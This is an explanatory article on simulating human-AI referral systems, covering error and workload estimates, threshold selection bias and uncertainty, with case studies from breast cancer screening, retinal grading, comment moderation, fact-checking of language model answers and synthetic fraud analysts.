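Converting referrals into hours needs care because referred cases tend to be slow. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) considers a rule that refers 1% of wildlife camera images to people, which would reduce the number they look at from 109,000 a month to about 1,000. The paper estimates that this would take people at most about 3 hours, compared with 302, and allows 5 to 10 seconds for a difficult image and 1 second for an easy one. But the 302 hours assumes 10 seconds for every image. If only the 1,000 referred images are difficult, people could look at all 109,000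 in about 33 hours. The rule would then save 30 hours a month, which is still most of the 33 hours but only a tenth of the saving that the paper implies.

### Ten cases

Ten held-out cases are numbered from 1, where the model is least confident, to 10, where it is most confident. The model is wrong on cases 1, 2 and 4. The recorded human decisions are wrong on cases 2 and 9. The routing rule refers cases to a human in order, starting with case 1.

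| Cases referred | Errors under the rule | Expected errors, random referral | Errors, best possible referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (model alone) | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.9 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 5 to 8 | 1 | 2.5 to 2.2 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 10 (person alone) | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |

With two referrals, the person corrects case 1 but makes the same mistake as the model on case 2, and the model is still wrong on case 4. With four referrals, only case 2 is wrong. From the ninth referral on, the person's mistake on case 9 replaces the model's correct answer. The perfect reviewer that Muric and Minton assumed would have cut the errors to zero at four referrals and kept them there.

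Comparing the rule with random referral shows how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right cases. As more cases are referred at random, the expected number of errors changes linearly from that of the model alone to that of the person alone. Referring four cases at random would avoid 0.4 errors on average, because the person is more accurate than the model. The rule avoids two, so using the model's confidence scores to choose the cases avoids the other 1.6. If a rule does no better than random referral, its ranking of cases is useless, even if the system makes fewer errors than the model alone.

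*Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) describes the best possible order of referral for a pair of models, and the method works equally well for a model and a person. It first refers the cases that only the model gets wrong, then those that both get right or both get wrong, and finally those that only the person gets wrong. In the example, it refers cases 1 and 4 first, which leaves one error after two referrals. This method requires the labels, so nobody could use it on new cases, but it shows how much a better ranking could achieve. Here a better ranking could save two referrals but could not remove the last error, because both the model and the person are wrong on case 2.

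This limit can be tight. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a small language model answered 1,218 test questions and could pass some of them to a larger one. The small model made 89 errors, but the larger model was right on only 37 of those questions, so even perfect referral would leave 52 errors. The larger model also got 100 questions wrong that the small model got right, so passing it every question would have added a net 63 errors.

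Palomba and colleagues recommend measuring the gain on the referred cases separately from the gain of the whole system. In the ten cases with four referrals, the model was right on one of the referred cases and the person on three, a gain of 50 percentage points. Across all ten cases the gain is 20 points, because people decided only four of them. In one of Palomba and colleagues' datasets, a collection of small photographs, the gain on referred cases was about 26.5 points when people decided a tenth of the images and 1.9 points when they decided them all. Multiplying each figure by the share of images referred gives overall gains of roughly 2.7 and 1.9 points, so people added more by deciding a tenth of the images than by deciding all of them.

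On a set of galaxy photographs, people did worse than the model on the referred cases whenever they took more than 30% of the photographs. They seemed to do better when they took 10% or 20%, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Palomba and colleagues concluded that referral would not improve on full automation for these photographs.

The best number of referrals also depends on the cost of a human decision. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) treats this cost as a fixed charge for every referral. If the charge is a fraction c of the cost of an error, then in the ten cases one referral has a total cost of 2 + c and four have a total cost of 1 + 4c. Four referrals are better only if c is below one third, meaning that an error costs more than three human decisions.

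### Why "four" looks too good

An analyst who picks four referrals from this table and reports an error rate of one in ten will probably be too optimistic. Four looks best because of where the errors happen to fall in these ten cases. Suppose in ten new cases from the same source, the model is wrong on cases 1, 3 and 6, and the person is wrong on cases 4 and 8. Each makes as many errors as before, but four referrals now leave two errors, while three would leave one.

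Chance makes each count in the table a little higher or lower than its long-run average. The lowest count tends to be one that chance has lowered, so it usually understates the errors to expect on new cases.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with real data in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled 100 studies of a nine-question depression questionnaire, with a total of 44,503 participants. They drew 1,000 random samples of each of several sizes, chose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity in each sample, and measured its accuracy on that same sample. They compared these results with the accuracy of the whole pool's best threshold, a score of 8 or more, measured on the whole pool.

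| People in each sample | Average overstatement of sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points |
| 200 | 4.9 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points |

The average specificity stayed within 1 point of the true value. In samples of 100, the chosen threshold ranged from 2 to 21. When Levis and colleagues instead fixed the threshold at 8 in advance, the average error in sensitivity was under 1 point at every sample size.

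Sensitivity is affected more because it depends on the positive cases, which are few. About 10% of the participants had major depression, so a sample of 1,000 contained about 100 positive cases. A screening service that finds cancer in six of every 1,000 women would need data on about 17,000 women to include 100 cancers.

Fixing the threshold on separate data removes this bias, but it can return if a team tests several models or rules on the held-out cases and keeps the best, because those cases have then become threshold-setting data. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023), written by staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes a way to limit the bias from reusing test data. The method substantially reduces overfitting but makes the reported performance less certain.

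### A simulation of German breast screening

Leibig and colleagues applied the same procedure to mammograms from eight German sites. Two radiologists had read each mammogram independently, without a model. The researchers used the decisions the radiologists recorded before any consensus conference, and averaged the results over the two.

They set both thresholds on the threshold-setting data. The lower one was the score that 97% of cancers exceeded, so the model would wrongly clear about 3% of cancers without a radiologist. The upper one was the score that 98% of normal examinations stayed below, so the model would wrongly flag about 2% of them. They also published results for other pairs of thresholds, which show that the chosen pair was not a lucky exception.

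The test sets, which included extra cancers, contained 1,670 cancers and 19,997 normal examinations from the six sites that had supplied the training data, and 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two other sites. Petrick and colleagues note that adding positive cases need not distort sensitivity or specificity, because sensitivity is calculated only from positive cases and specificity only from negative ones. But Leibig and colleagues had also added examinations sent to a consensus conference, including some that turned out to be normal. This made the normal examinations in their data harder to classify than usual, which would make specificity look too low.

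Reweighting corrects for this. Suppose a test set has 100 normal examinations, half of which went to a conference. The system wrongly flags 20 of those 50 and one of the other 50, so its specificity is 60% in the first group, 98% in the second and 79% overall. If only 5% of normal examinations in the population go to a conference, the system's expected specificity in the population is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 98%, or 96.1%.

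An equivalent method is to weight each case by the number of people it represents. *Accuracy of the Whooley questions and the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale* tested a short depression screen in early pregnancy. The researchers interviewed 287 of the 906 women who had screened positive and 258 of the 9,057 who had screened negative. Each woman interviewed therefore represented about three women if she had screened positive and about 35 if she had screened negative. A woman with depression whom the screen had missed counted about 11 times as much as one it had detected.

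Another solution is to keep the extra cancers in a separate set. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* describes a British test that used a representative set of 26,000 women, 526 of whom had cancer, and a second set of only cancers. Testers can estimate recall rates and workload from the representative set without weighting, while the extra cancers make sensitivity estimates more precise.

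Leibig and colleagues obtained these results at the two sites kept entirely for testing:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Normal examinations that the model cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, chosen thresholds (97% and 98%) | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, thresholds of 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
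| Referral, thresholds of 99% and 97% | 91.8% | 92.6% | 44.5% |

The model alone had lower sensitivity and specificity than a radiologist. With the chosen thresholds, however, referral raised sensitivity by 2.6 points and specificity by 1.0 point (before rounding) above the radiologist's, because the model was better than the radiologists on the examinations where it was confident. Its AUC was 0.951 over all examinations at these sites and 0.982 over the confident ones. Some rise is inevitable when the uncertain cases are excluded, so the direct comparison with the radiologists' decisions on the same confident examinations is stronger evidence.

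Choosing the thresholds does not seem to have inflated the measured gains much. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 points and specificity by 0.4 on the threshold-setting data, compared with 4.0 and 0.5 points on new women from the same six sites. The model alone performed less consistently. The researchers had set its single threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, but at the two new sites its sensitivity was 2.6 points lower than theirs.

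The labels include only cancers that screening had found, so the two readers together have a sensitivity of 100% by definition. The gain in sensitivity shows that one reader would catch more of these cancers with the model than without it, but the simulation cannot show that the programme as a whole would find more cancers.

Clearing 63% of normal examinations would save closer to half of the radiologist's time, rather than 63%, because mammograms tagged normal are quicker to read. Eisemann and colleagues reported median reading times of 16 seconds for these and 30 seconds for untagged ones.

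### How precise the estimate is

A different set of women, or different radiologists, would have given somewhat different figures. Leibig and colleagues estimated this uncertainty with the bootstrap. The analyst draws n examinations at random from a test set of n, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. The analyst then recalculates the sensitivity and specificity, and repeats the process 1,000 times. The range containing the middle 95% of the results for each measure is its 95% confidence interval.

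For the human decisions, Leibig and colleagues also picked one of the two recorded readings of each examination at random in every repetition. At the two new sites, the interval for sensitivity was 85.6% to 88.7% for a radiologist and 88.5% to 91.1% for the referral system. The system and the radiologist judged the same examinations, and their decisions on the referred ones are identical by construction, so the slight overlap between the intervals does not mean that the difference could easily be due to chance.

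A permutation test takes account of this pairing. In each of 10,000 trials, the researchers randomly chose, for each examination, whether to swap the system's decision with the radiologist's, and then recalculated the difference. The swaps hardly ever produced a difference as large as the real one (p < 0.0001 for both sensitivity and specificity), whereas they often would have if the system and the radiologist were equally good.

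The readers in the German data were anonymous, so these intervals do not account for some radiologists being consistently better than others. Picking one of two readings captures only the disagreement between radiologists about a particular mammogram. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow for a service with different staff. Petrick and colleagues say that an analysis should allow for variation among both readers and cases if its conclusions are to hold for other readers and patients.

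van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, could do this because they knew who had made each of 40,829 readings by 21 Dutch radiologists. In each repetition they first drew 21 radiologists at random, again with replacement, and then drew cases from those that each of these radiologists had read. The same reasoning applies wherever cases come in groups. *Calibrated Evidence Inference* resampled whole articles, since several questions about one article are not independent pieces of evidence.

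### What the estimate assumes

The count is exact for the past cases, given their labels. Using it to predict how the system will do on new cases requires five assumptions:

- people decide referred cases as they did before
- nobody overrules the model on the cases it keeps
- the labels are right
- future cases resemble past ones
- the decision on one case does not affect another

People made the recorded decisions when they were seeing every case. In the earlier example of 1,000 mammograms, cancer is more than twice as common among the referred cases as among all the women, so the radiologist may start to read differently. Using two thresholds can reduce this problem, because the model then removes many of the obvious cancers as well as the obvious normals. Leibig and colleagues report that cancer was about as common among their referred examinations as in the whole population. Radiologists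 might still change their habits if they knew they were seeing only images on which the model had low confidence.

The assumption that nobody overrules the model holds if the model decides alone. But Leibig and colleagues intend for a radiologist to see the model's normal reports and warnings and be able to reject either. They assume in their simulation that the radiologist accepts every suggestion, and argue that correcting a wrong one can only improve the result. However, radiologists may also reject correct warnings, so the real gain in sensitivity could be smaller than the simulated one. Eisemann and colleagues' data from routine screening can help to check this.

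When there are few cases, a single wrong label can change which rule is chosen. Suppose case 4 in the ten-case example is mislabelled, and the model was right and the person wrong. One referral then leaves one error and four leave two, so the best number of referrals falls from four to one. Leibig and colleagues reduced the risk of wrong labels by counting an examination as normal only if a later one was also normal. This excluded some women who had reached the end of the screening age or stopped attending. Outcomes are often missing for particular kinds of case, and this is a mild example.

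Testing at other sites gives some evidence on whether future cases will resemble past ones. Petrick and colleagues advise developers to separate training and test data by site, or at least by time. Leibig and colleagues' two extra sites meet this standard, but they belong to the same national programme as the other six. The researchers also left out all but three makes of mammography machine. The results may not apply to the excluded makes, which had produced 12.3% of the images.

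Finally, the calculation assumes that the result for one case does not depend on who decides the others, which Palomba and colleagues state formally as the stable unit treatment value assumption. This assumption fails when referred cases compete for the same people, as in the queue of reviewers described earlier and in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which models experts with limited capacity. A service that can review 50 cases a day may receive 50 referrals a day on average but 70 on some days, when 20 cases must wait or get a hurried decision. Petrick and colleagues describe FDA work that uses queueing theory to estimate how long patients wait when a model decides whose images radiologists read first. The wait depends on how fast patients arrive, how fast radiologists read and how many radiologists are on site. An analyst who has the arrival time of each past case can include such delays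 by replaying the cases in order, queueing each referred case and counting how many wait too long.

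## What simulations with recorded decisions have found

In simulations with recorded decisions, a model and people together usually make fewer errors than either alone, though the gain is often small. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) gave an early general description of the method in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*. They treated automation as a choice of which cases to leave to the model and how much human effort to spend on each of the others.

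### Several doctors for one photograph

In their formulation, an organisation divides its cases into a set S for the model and a set T for people. It gives each case x in T an amount of human effort k(x), such as a number of doctors, and tries to minimise

Σ g(x) over S + Σ f(x, k(x)) over T, where the k(x) add up to at most B

Here g(x) is the model's loss on a case, f(x, k) is the human loss after k units of effort, and B is the total effort available. This is the earlier system-error formula, except that a referred case can get more than one human opinion.

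Solving the problem exactly requires knowing the human and model losses for every case, so Raghu and colleagues used a simpler rule. It ranks all cases by a triage score, which is the expected human loss minus the expected model loss, and sends the cases with the highest scores to the model. The remaining cases each get the same amount of human effort. With 1,000 cases and 1,000 human opinions available, automating half of the cases leaves two opinions for each of the others, and automating 80% leaves five.

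Raghu and colleagues tested the rule on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to detect damage caused by diabetes. Several doctors had graded each photograph independently, and a group of doctors had then discussed it and agreed on a grade, which served as the label. They trained two small networks to predict where the doctors and the model would go wrong, and used the difference between the predictions as the triage score. For each referred photograph, they drew the required number of recorded grades at random and took the majority decision on whether the patient needed a specialist.

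Doctors were wrong on about 5.5% of the photographs, the model alone on 4%, and the best combination on about 3.5%. The last figure is probably a little too low, because it is the best result from many ways of dividing the photographs, all measured on the same test set.

The fall from 4% to 3.5% combines a gain from choosing the right cases with a gain from extra opinions. To separate the two in an invented example, suppose a model makes 40 errors on 1,000 photographs, 30 of them on the 200 it refers to doctors. If one doctor grades each referred photograph and makes 27 errors, the system makes 37 in total, so choosing the cases removes three. If five doctors grade each one and their majority is wrong on 25, the system makes 35, so the extra opinions remove two more.

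Extra opinions help less when doctors struggle with the same photographs. If three doctors each have a 20% chance of being wrong on every photograph, independently, their majority is wrong on 10.4% of photographs. If each instead has a 40% chance of being wrong on the same half of the photographs, still independently, and is never wrong on the rest, the average doctor is just as accurate, but the majority is wrong on 17.6%. An analyst with several recorded grades for each photograph can measure this effect instead of assuming independence.

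The extra opinions also take time. Raghu and colleagues' method uses all the available human grades, which was at least one per photograph. It makes 20 fewer errors per 1,000 photographs than doctors working alone with the same effort. It makes only five fewer than the model alone, so avoiding each of those errors takes at least 200 grades.

The researchers also looked for photographs on which decisions could be safely automated. The trained predictors picked out a group, 44% of the test set, on which the model made no errors. On a second set with noisier labels, the error-free share was 10%. It would have been 24% without two errors in one of the three training runs. A group of cases with no errors in one test may therefore contain errors in another.

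### CoDoC: learning when to defer

Leibig and colleagues chose their two thresholds by trying many pairs. When the threshold-setting data contain few positive cases, many pairs do equally well, so the choice among them is arbitrary. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed a system, CoDoC, to deal with this problem. CoDoC estimates smooth curves of how often the model and the clinicians are right at each model score, then refers cases to clinicians in the score range where they do better. It gave nearly the same results as searching for thresholds when data were plentiful, and did better on new cases when data were scarce.

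CoDoC needs only the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the label for each past case, as Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) explain in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*. A hospital could therefore add it to a commercial model without changing the model.

The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. For each referred woman, the simulation used the recorded result of the whole double-reading process, including any arbitration, so the researchers did not have to guess missing decisions. They also tested CoDoC on two American datasets.

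| Data | Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Britain | Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Britain | CoDoC, set to raise specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| Britain | CoDoC, set to raise sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| US, first dataset | One radiologist | 50.0% | 88.0% |
| US, first dataset | Model alone | 48.3% | 86.3% |
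| US, first dataset | CoDoC, set to raise specificity | 50.0% | 91.2% |
| US, second dataset | One radiologist | 96.7% | 84.5% |
| US, second dataset | Model alone | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| US, second dataset | CoDoC | 96.7% | 90.9% |

In the British data, the setting that raised specificity reduced recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 21%.

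The setting that raised sensitivity also lowered specificity by one percentage point, which the researchers counted as "non-inferior" because the fall was less than 5 points. Per 1,000 women, this setting would find about 0.5 more cancers and recall about ten more healthy women, or roughly 18 needless recalls for each additional cancer. A screening programme might reasonably decide that the extra cancers found don't justify the extra recalls.

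The test set behind the second American result contained only about 30 cancers, so the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% corresponds to 29 cancers found and the model's 86.7% to 26. Finding one more or one fewer would change either figure by over 3 points.

The researchers also tested CoDoC with five commercial models, simulating decisions about who needed a tuberculosis test from the chest X-rays of 23,954 people in Bangladesh. Using CoDoC to combine radiologists with three of the models raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points over the model alone, with similar sensitivity. CoDoC gave no significant gain with the two most accurate models.

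Dvijotham and colleagues tested whether a better rule could have helped those two models by fitting a very flexible one directly to the test cases. This would normally make results look far too good, but the rule still barely improved on the models alone. No rule based only on those models' scores could therefore have gained much from these radiologists' decisions. Any organisation with recorded decisions can run the same check before paying for human review.

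Other researchers have since built on CoDoC. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) describes a system for grading liver scarring that reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%. The model was better than the radiologists at assessing early scarring but worse at assessing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage.

### The same model in two positions

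CoDoC can leave the normal process intact for the women it refers, but replacing one of two readers changes the process for everyone, and the result depends on which reader the model replaces. In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024) simulated replacing each reader in turn on 249,402 screenings from southern Denmark, using the same commercial model and threshold each time. They also simulated triage, in which the model alone decided half of the screenings, those with the lowest and highest risk, and the usual double reading decided the rest.

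| | Cancers detected per 1,000 | Change in sensitivity | Change in arbitration rate | Change in human readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers with arbitration | 6.03 | | | |
| Model replaces first reader | 6.09 | no significant change | +0.99 points | −48.8% |
| Model replaces second reader | 5.91 | −1.58 points | +1.22 points | −48.7% |
| Model triages | 6.14 | +1.33 points | −0.88 points | −49.7% |

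Over the whole dataset, replacing the first reader instead of the second would have found about 45 more cancers, because the second readers in this region were more experienced and more accurate. A test of the model alone would have given the same results for both arrangements. A service whose more experienced readers go first might find the opposite, and a service that introduces a model could also change which readers go first.

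Like Sharma and colleagues, Elhakim and colleagues had to fill in missing arbitration decisions. They simulated an arbitrator as accurate as the real ones had been, rather than letting the second reader's opinion overrule the model. This meant the model's extra findings could be upheld, but it assumes that arbitrators would be as accurate on disagreements with a model as on disagreements between people.

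The triage result warrants some caution because the researchers chose its thresholds on the same screenings they used to test it. They chose thresholds that left half of the screenings to human readers and kept the recall rate unchanged. Danish guidelines do not allow a model to replace both readers, so the region could not have adopted the arrangement with the best results.

### Readings saved and arbitrations added

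*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies covering about 1.03 million screenings. Most of the studies were simulations, but some reported live use. Across the triage studies, the cancer detection rate was 2% higher than with conventional reading, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and recalls were 11% lower. Across the studies in which the model acted as an independent reader, detection was 2% lower and recalls were 12% higher, but neither change was statistically significant.

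The detection rates under triage are nearly identical partly by design. Sossavi and colleagues note that each team had set its thresholds to preserve the programme's existing sensitivity. The pooled figure is therefore better evidence of whether teams can hit this target than of how many cancers a model could add.

Triage and replacing a reader differ most in how they affect workload. Sossavi and colleagues report that triage reduced initial readings by 44% to 70%, although their table includes an American simulation with a reduction of 19%. Replacing a reader halved initial readings in nearly every study, but its effect on the number of arbitrations ranged from a 21% fall in a live Swedish study to a 305% rise in an Australian simulation.

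Extra arbitrations can take up much of the time saved by replacing a reader. By Kelly and colleagues' timings, a reading takes 25 seconds and an arbitration takes 132 seconds, so replacing one reader for 1,000 women saves 6.9 hours of reading. In the Australian simulation, the arbitration rate rose by 15 percentage points. The 150 extra arbitrations would take 5.5 hours, leaving a saving of only 1.4 hours. In Denmark, replacing the second reader added about 12 arbitrations per 1,000 women, which would take less than half an hour.

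At these speeds, replacing a reader no longer saves time once it adds about 19 percentage points to the arbitration rate. The size of the increase depends heavily on the threshold. With a stricter threshold, the same Australian model added 5 points instead of 15.

### Moderating online comments

Websites face a similar problem when they have more comments than moderators can read. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, defined a measure for this situation called oracle-model collaborative accuracy. It is the share of comments labelled correctly when moderators review a fixed share α and the model decides the rest. If moderators never make a mistake, then

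system accuracy = model accuracy + α × review efficiency

Review efficiency is the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong. For example, if a model is 92% accurate, review efficiency is 30%, and moderators can review a tenth of the comments, the system's accuracy is 95%.

Real moderators make mistakes, so their error rate on the reviewed comments has to be subtracted from the review efficiency. With an error rate of 10%, accuracy in the example rises to 94% instead of 95%.

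Kivlichan and colleagues trained models on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 news sites. They compared sending moderators the comments that the model rated most likely to be toxic with sending them those on which it was least certain. The first method would put a comment with a 95% predicted chance of toxicity near the front of the queue, although the model is probably right about it. The second would start with comments that have a 50% chance.

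Reviewing uncertain comments raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. On the Wikipedia comments, switching to the uncertainty queue improved the system's AUC more than any change of model did. But as the share of comments that moderators could review grew, the toxicity queue eventually became more efficient at finding errors, and it did so at a smaller share on the news sites than on Wikipedia. A website may also have other reasons to use the toxicity queue, such as a rule that a person must approve every removal.

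The news comments also show that accuracy can be misleading. The standard model's accuracy rose from 92.3% on Wikipedia to 96.3% on the news sites, while its AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.780. Only about 2.5% of the news comments were toxic, so a model that labelled every comment harmless would have been about 97.5% accurate.

This study used the label in place of the moderator's decision, so it had no human baseline. Its results therefore compare ways of finding model errors, and the gains in system performance are upper limits.

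### Checking what language models write

Developers of language models use both people and other models to check the models' answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested referral on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Carefully selected human raters labelled each sentence "accurate" or "inaccurate". An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was its most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave that verdict.

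The researchers then paid 475 people to check all the sentences without the AI rater's help. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, the majority vote on each sentence 80.6%, and the AI rater 87.7%. On the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human majority for those sentences raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

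This gain of 1.6 points means about 30 fewer errors. The referred sentences received an average of 5.5 human ratings each, or about 1,500 in total, which is 50 for each error avoided. Most of these were additional ratings of the same sentences. In a later round, individual unassisted raters were right on 69.3% of the same 280 sentences. One such rating per sentence would have given the system an accuracy of about 89.0%, so most of the gain came from choosing the right sentences to refer, and voting added little.

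Jain and colleagues picked 0.62 because it was among the thresholds with the highest combined accuracy on these same sentences, so 89.3% is probably slightly too high. Combined accuracy was also higher than the AI rater's at a range of other thresholds, so the whole gain is unlikely to have come from a lucky choice.

Other studies measure only part of such a system. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) tests language models that grade students' short answers and leave uncertain ones to a teacher. Combining the models' own confidence with a measure of how varied the students' answers are gave higher accuracy for the same number of answers left to teachers. This shows that the combined score ranks answers better, but the accuracy of the final grades also depends on the teachers.

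Small checks can be hard to interpret too. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts reviewed some of a language model's decisions about information taken from clinical trial documents. They confirmed 35 of the 40 decisions with the lowest confidence and all 24 in a random sample of the others. Low confidence picked out some errors, but finding none in 24 is still compatible with an error rate of about 12% among the decisions that nobody reviewed.

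A random sample is nevertheless the right way to measure those hidden errors, since a service that checks only low-confidence answers misses the confident mistakes. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having a language model rate every answer and people rate a planned sample. In the simplest version, suppose the model approves 90% of all answers. In a random sample of 100, it approves 88 and people approve 83. The model's approval rate in the sample is 5 points too high, so the estimate for all answers is 85%. This method estimates overall quality but does not correct individual answers, so an organisation may need both a random sample and referral.

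### What stood in for the person

These studies all calculate what a system would have decided, but they obtained the human decisions in different ways.

| Study | Human decision on a referred case | How the researchers chose the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | Recorded grades drawn at random | Best result on the test photographs |
| Dvijotham and colleagues | Recorded decision of one reader or the whole process | Separate data |
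| Elhakim and colleagues | Recorded readings, with some simulated arbitration | Partly on the test screenings |
| Kivlichan and colleagues | Always correct | Several fixed review capacities |
| Jain and colleagues | Majority vote of paid raters | Best result on the test sentences |

Assuming that the person makes no mistakes can completely change a simulation's result. Seker, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader*, simulated triage in a Turkish screening programme with 105 cancers. The model cleared the mammograms with the lowest scores and one radiologist read the rest, which reduced human readings by 69.5%. They report that this system would have found 100 cancers, compared with 68 in the actual programme.

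The model had wrongly cleared five cancers, so a total of 100 means that the radiologist caught all the others. The programme's real readers had found only 67 of those 100. With the recorded decisions, triage would therefore still have required far fewer readings, but it would have found 67 cancers, one fewer than before, rather than improving detection. Sossavi and colleagues' pooled results for independent readers include another scenario from this study, with 101 cancers found instead of 68.

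Using recorded decisions avoids this mistake, but the results still assume that people will decide referred cases as they did before, and practice alone can change how they decide. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same pool of raters, who had more practice by then, individual accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. With the same threshold, the combined system reached 90.3%, one percentage point more than the estimate from the first round's decisions. Showing raters the evidence found by the AI rater had earlier raised combined accuracy to 91.3%, but it made no significant difference once the raters had more practice.

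## Simulations with artificial decision-makers

Recorded decisions are enough to simulate a rule that refers cases to one radiologist or to the usual double reading. Testing a rule that chooses among individual people takes far more data. If the rule can send any case to any of 50 fraud analysts, testing it on 10,000 cases requires 500,000 decisions, one from each analyst on each case, but a bank where one analyst reviews each case has only 10,000.

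When Alves, Sampaio and colleagues wrote *FiFAR* (2023), they knew of only two public datasets of real people's decisions suitable for developing such rules. One has 4,374 chest X-rays with readings by 22 experts. The other has 1,471 tweets that 170 paid annotators checked for hate speech, with about ten annotators per tweet and 87 tweets per annotator.

A company that already uses a routing rule also lacks human decisions on the cases the rule left to the model. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that a fraud team therefore cannot simply reuse its records to update the rule, because the cases its analysts reviewed differ systematically from the rest.

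Some researchers therefore replace the people with artificial decision-makers. An artificial decision-maker is a formula that gives a probability of error for each case, and the simulation uses that probability to draw the decision at random. This method can produce a decision on every case at almost no cost.

### Fifty artificial fraud analysts

The FiFAR dataset contains the decisions of 50 artificial analysts on applications to open a bank account. The applications are artificial too, but their creators generated them from a real bank's anonymised records. Each analyst can make two kinds of error, with these probabilities:

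P(reject a legitimate application) = σ(β₀ − αz)

P(accept a fraudulent application) = σ(β₁ + αz)

z = (w·x + w_M·M) / √(w·w + w_M²)

The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into a probability. A higher z makes the analyst lean towards acceptance, which means fewer wrongful rejections and more missed frauds. The value of z depends on the application's details, x, and on the model's score, M, rescaled to be zero at the model's threshold. The weights w and w_M set how much each influences the analyst. The constants β₀ and β₁ set the basic error rates, and α sets how strongly errors vary from case to case.

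For example, a hypothetical analyst with w = 0, w_M = −2, α = 4 and β₀ = β₁ = −1 looks only at the model's score. For an application at the model's threshold of 0.051, this analyst has a 27% chance of error whether the application is legitimate or fraudulent. At a score of 0.53, the chance of rejecting a legitimate application rises to 50%, and the chance of accepting a fraudulent one falls to 12%.

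Changing the weights produces different kinds of analyst. "Standard" analysts use the score and about twelve other features, and are on average as biased against older customers as the model is. "Model-agreeing" analysts rely heavily on the score, "sparse" ones use fewer features, and "unfair" ones wrongly reject older customers more often.

Alves and colleagues compared three ways of assigning the referred cases to analysts. The simplest is to assign them at random. The other two use a second model, trained on past decisions, to predict each analyst's errors. The greedy method takes the cases one at a time and gives each to the analyst predicted to do best on it, among those who still have capacity. The joint method finds the best assignment for a whole batch.

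The difference between greedy and joint assignment can be large. Suppose two analysts can take one case each. Ana has a 90% chance of being right on the first case and 80% on the second, and Ben has 85% and 50%. The greedy method gives the first case to Ana and the second to Ben, for an expected 1.4 correct decisions. The joint method gives the first case to Ben and the second to Ana, which raises the expected number to 1.65.

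The table shows weighted error scores for different teams when analysts could take up to half of each batch of 5,000 cases. Missed frauds count much more than wrongful rejections. The model alone scored 918.

| Analysts in the team | Random assignment | Greedy | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 750 | 776 | 768 |
| Standard | 731 | 757 | 777 |
| Model-agreeing | 814 | 905 | 784 |
| Sparse | 764 | 758 | 737 |
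| Unfair | 712 | 712 | 682 |

With standard analysts, random assignment did best, so predicting each person's errors made the results worse. With the other three kinds, joint assignment did best. Alves and colleagues suggest that these analysts are easier to predict because fewer features, or one dominant feature, drive their errors, and suspect that the training data contained too few frauds to predict errors well. Every row uses the same applications and fraud labels, so a researcher who simulated only one kind of analyst could have found either rule better, depending on the kind chosen.

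The unfair team had the lowest costs because the cost formula counts wrongful rejections the same way whoever they affect. With random assignment, one age group's wrongful rejection rate was five times the other's in the unfair team and about three times in the standard team.

### DeCCaF: assigning cases under workload limits

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) develops the joint method into a system called DeCCaF. It needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is what an ordinary fraud team records.

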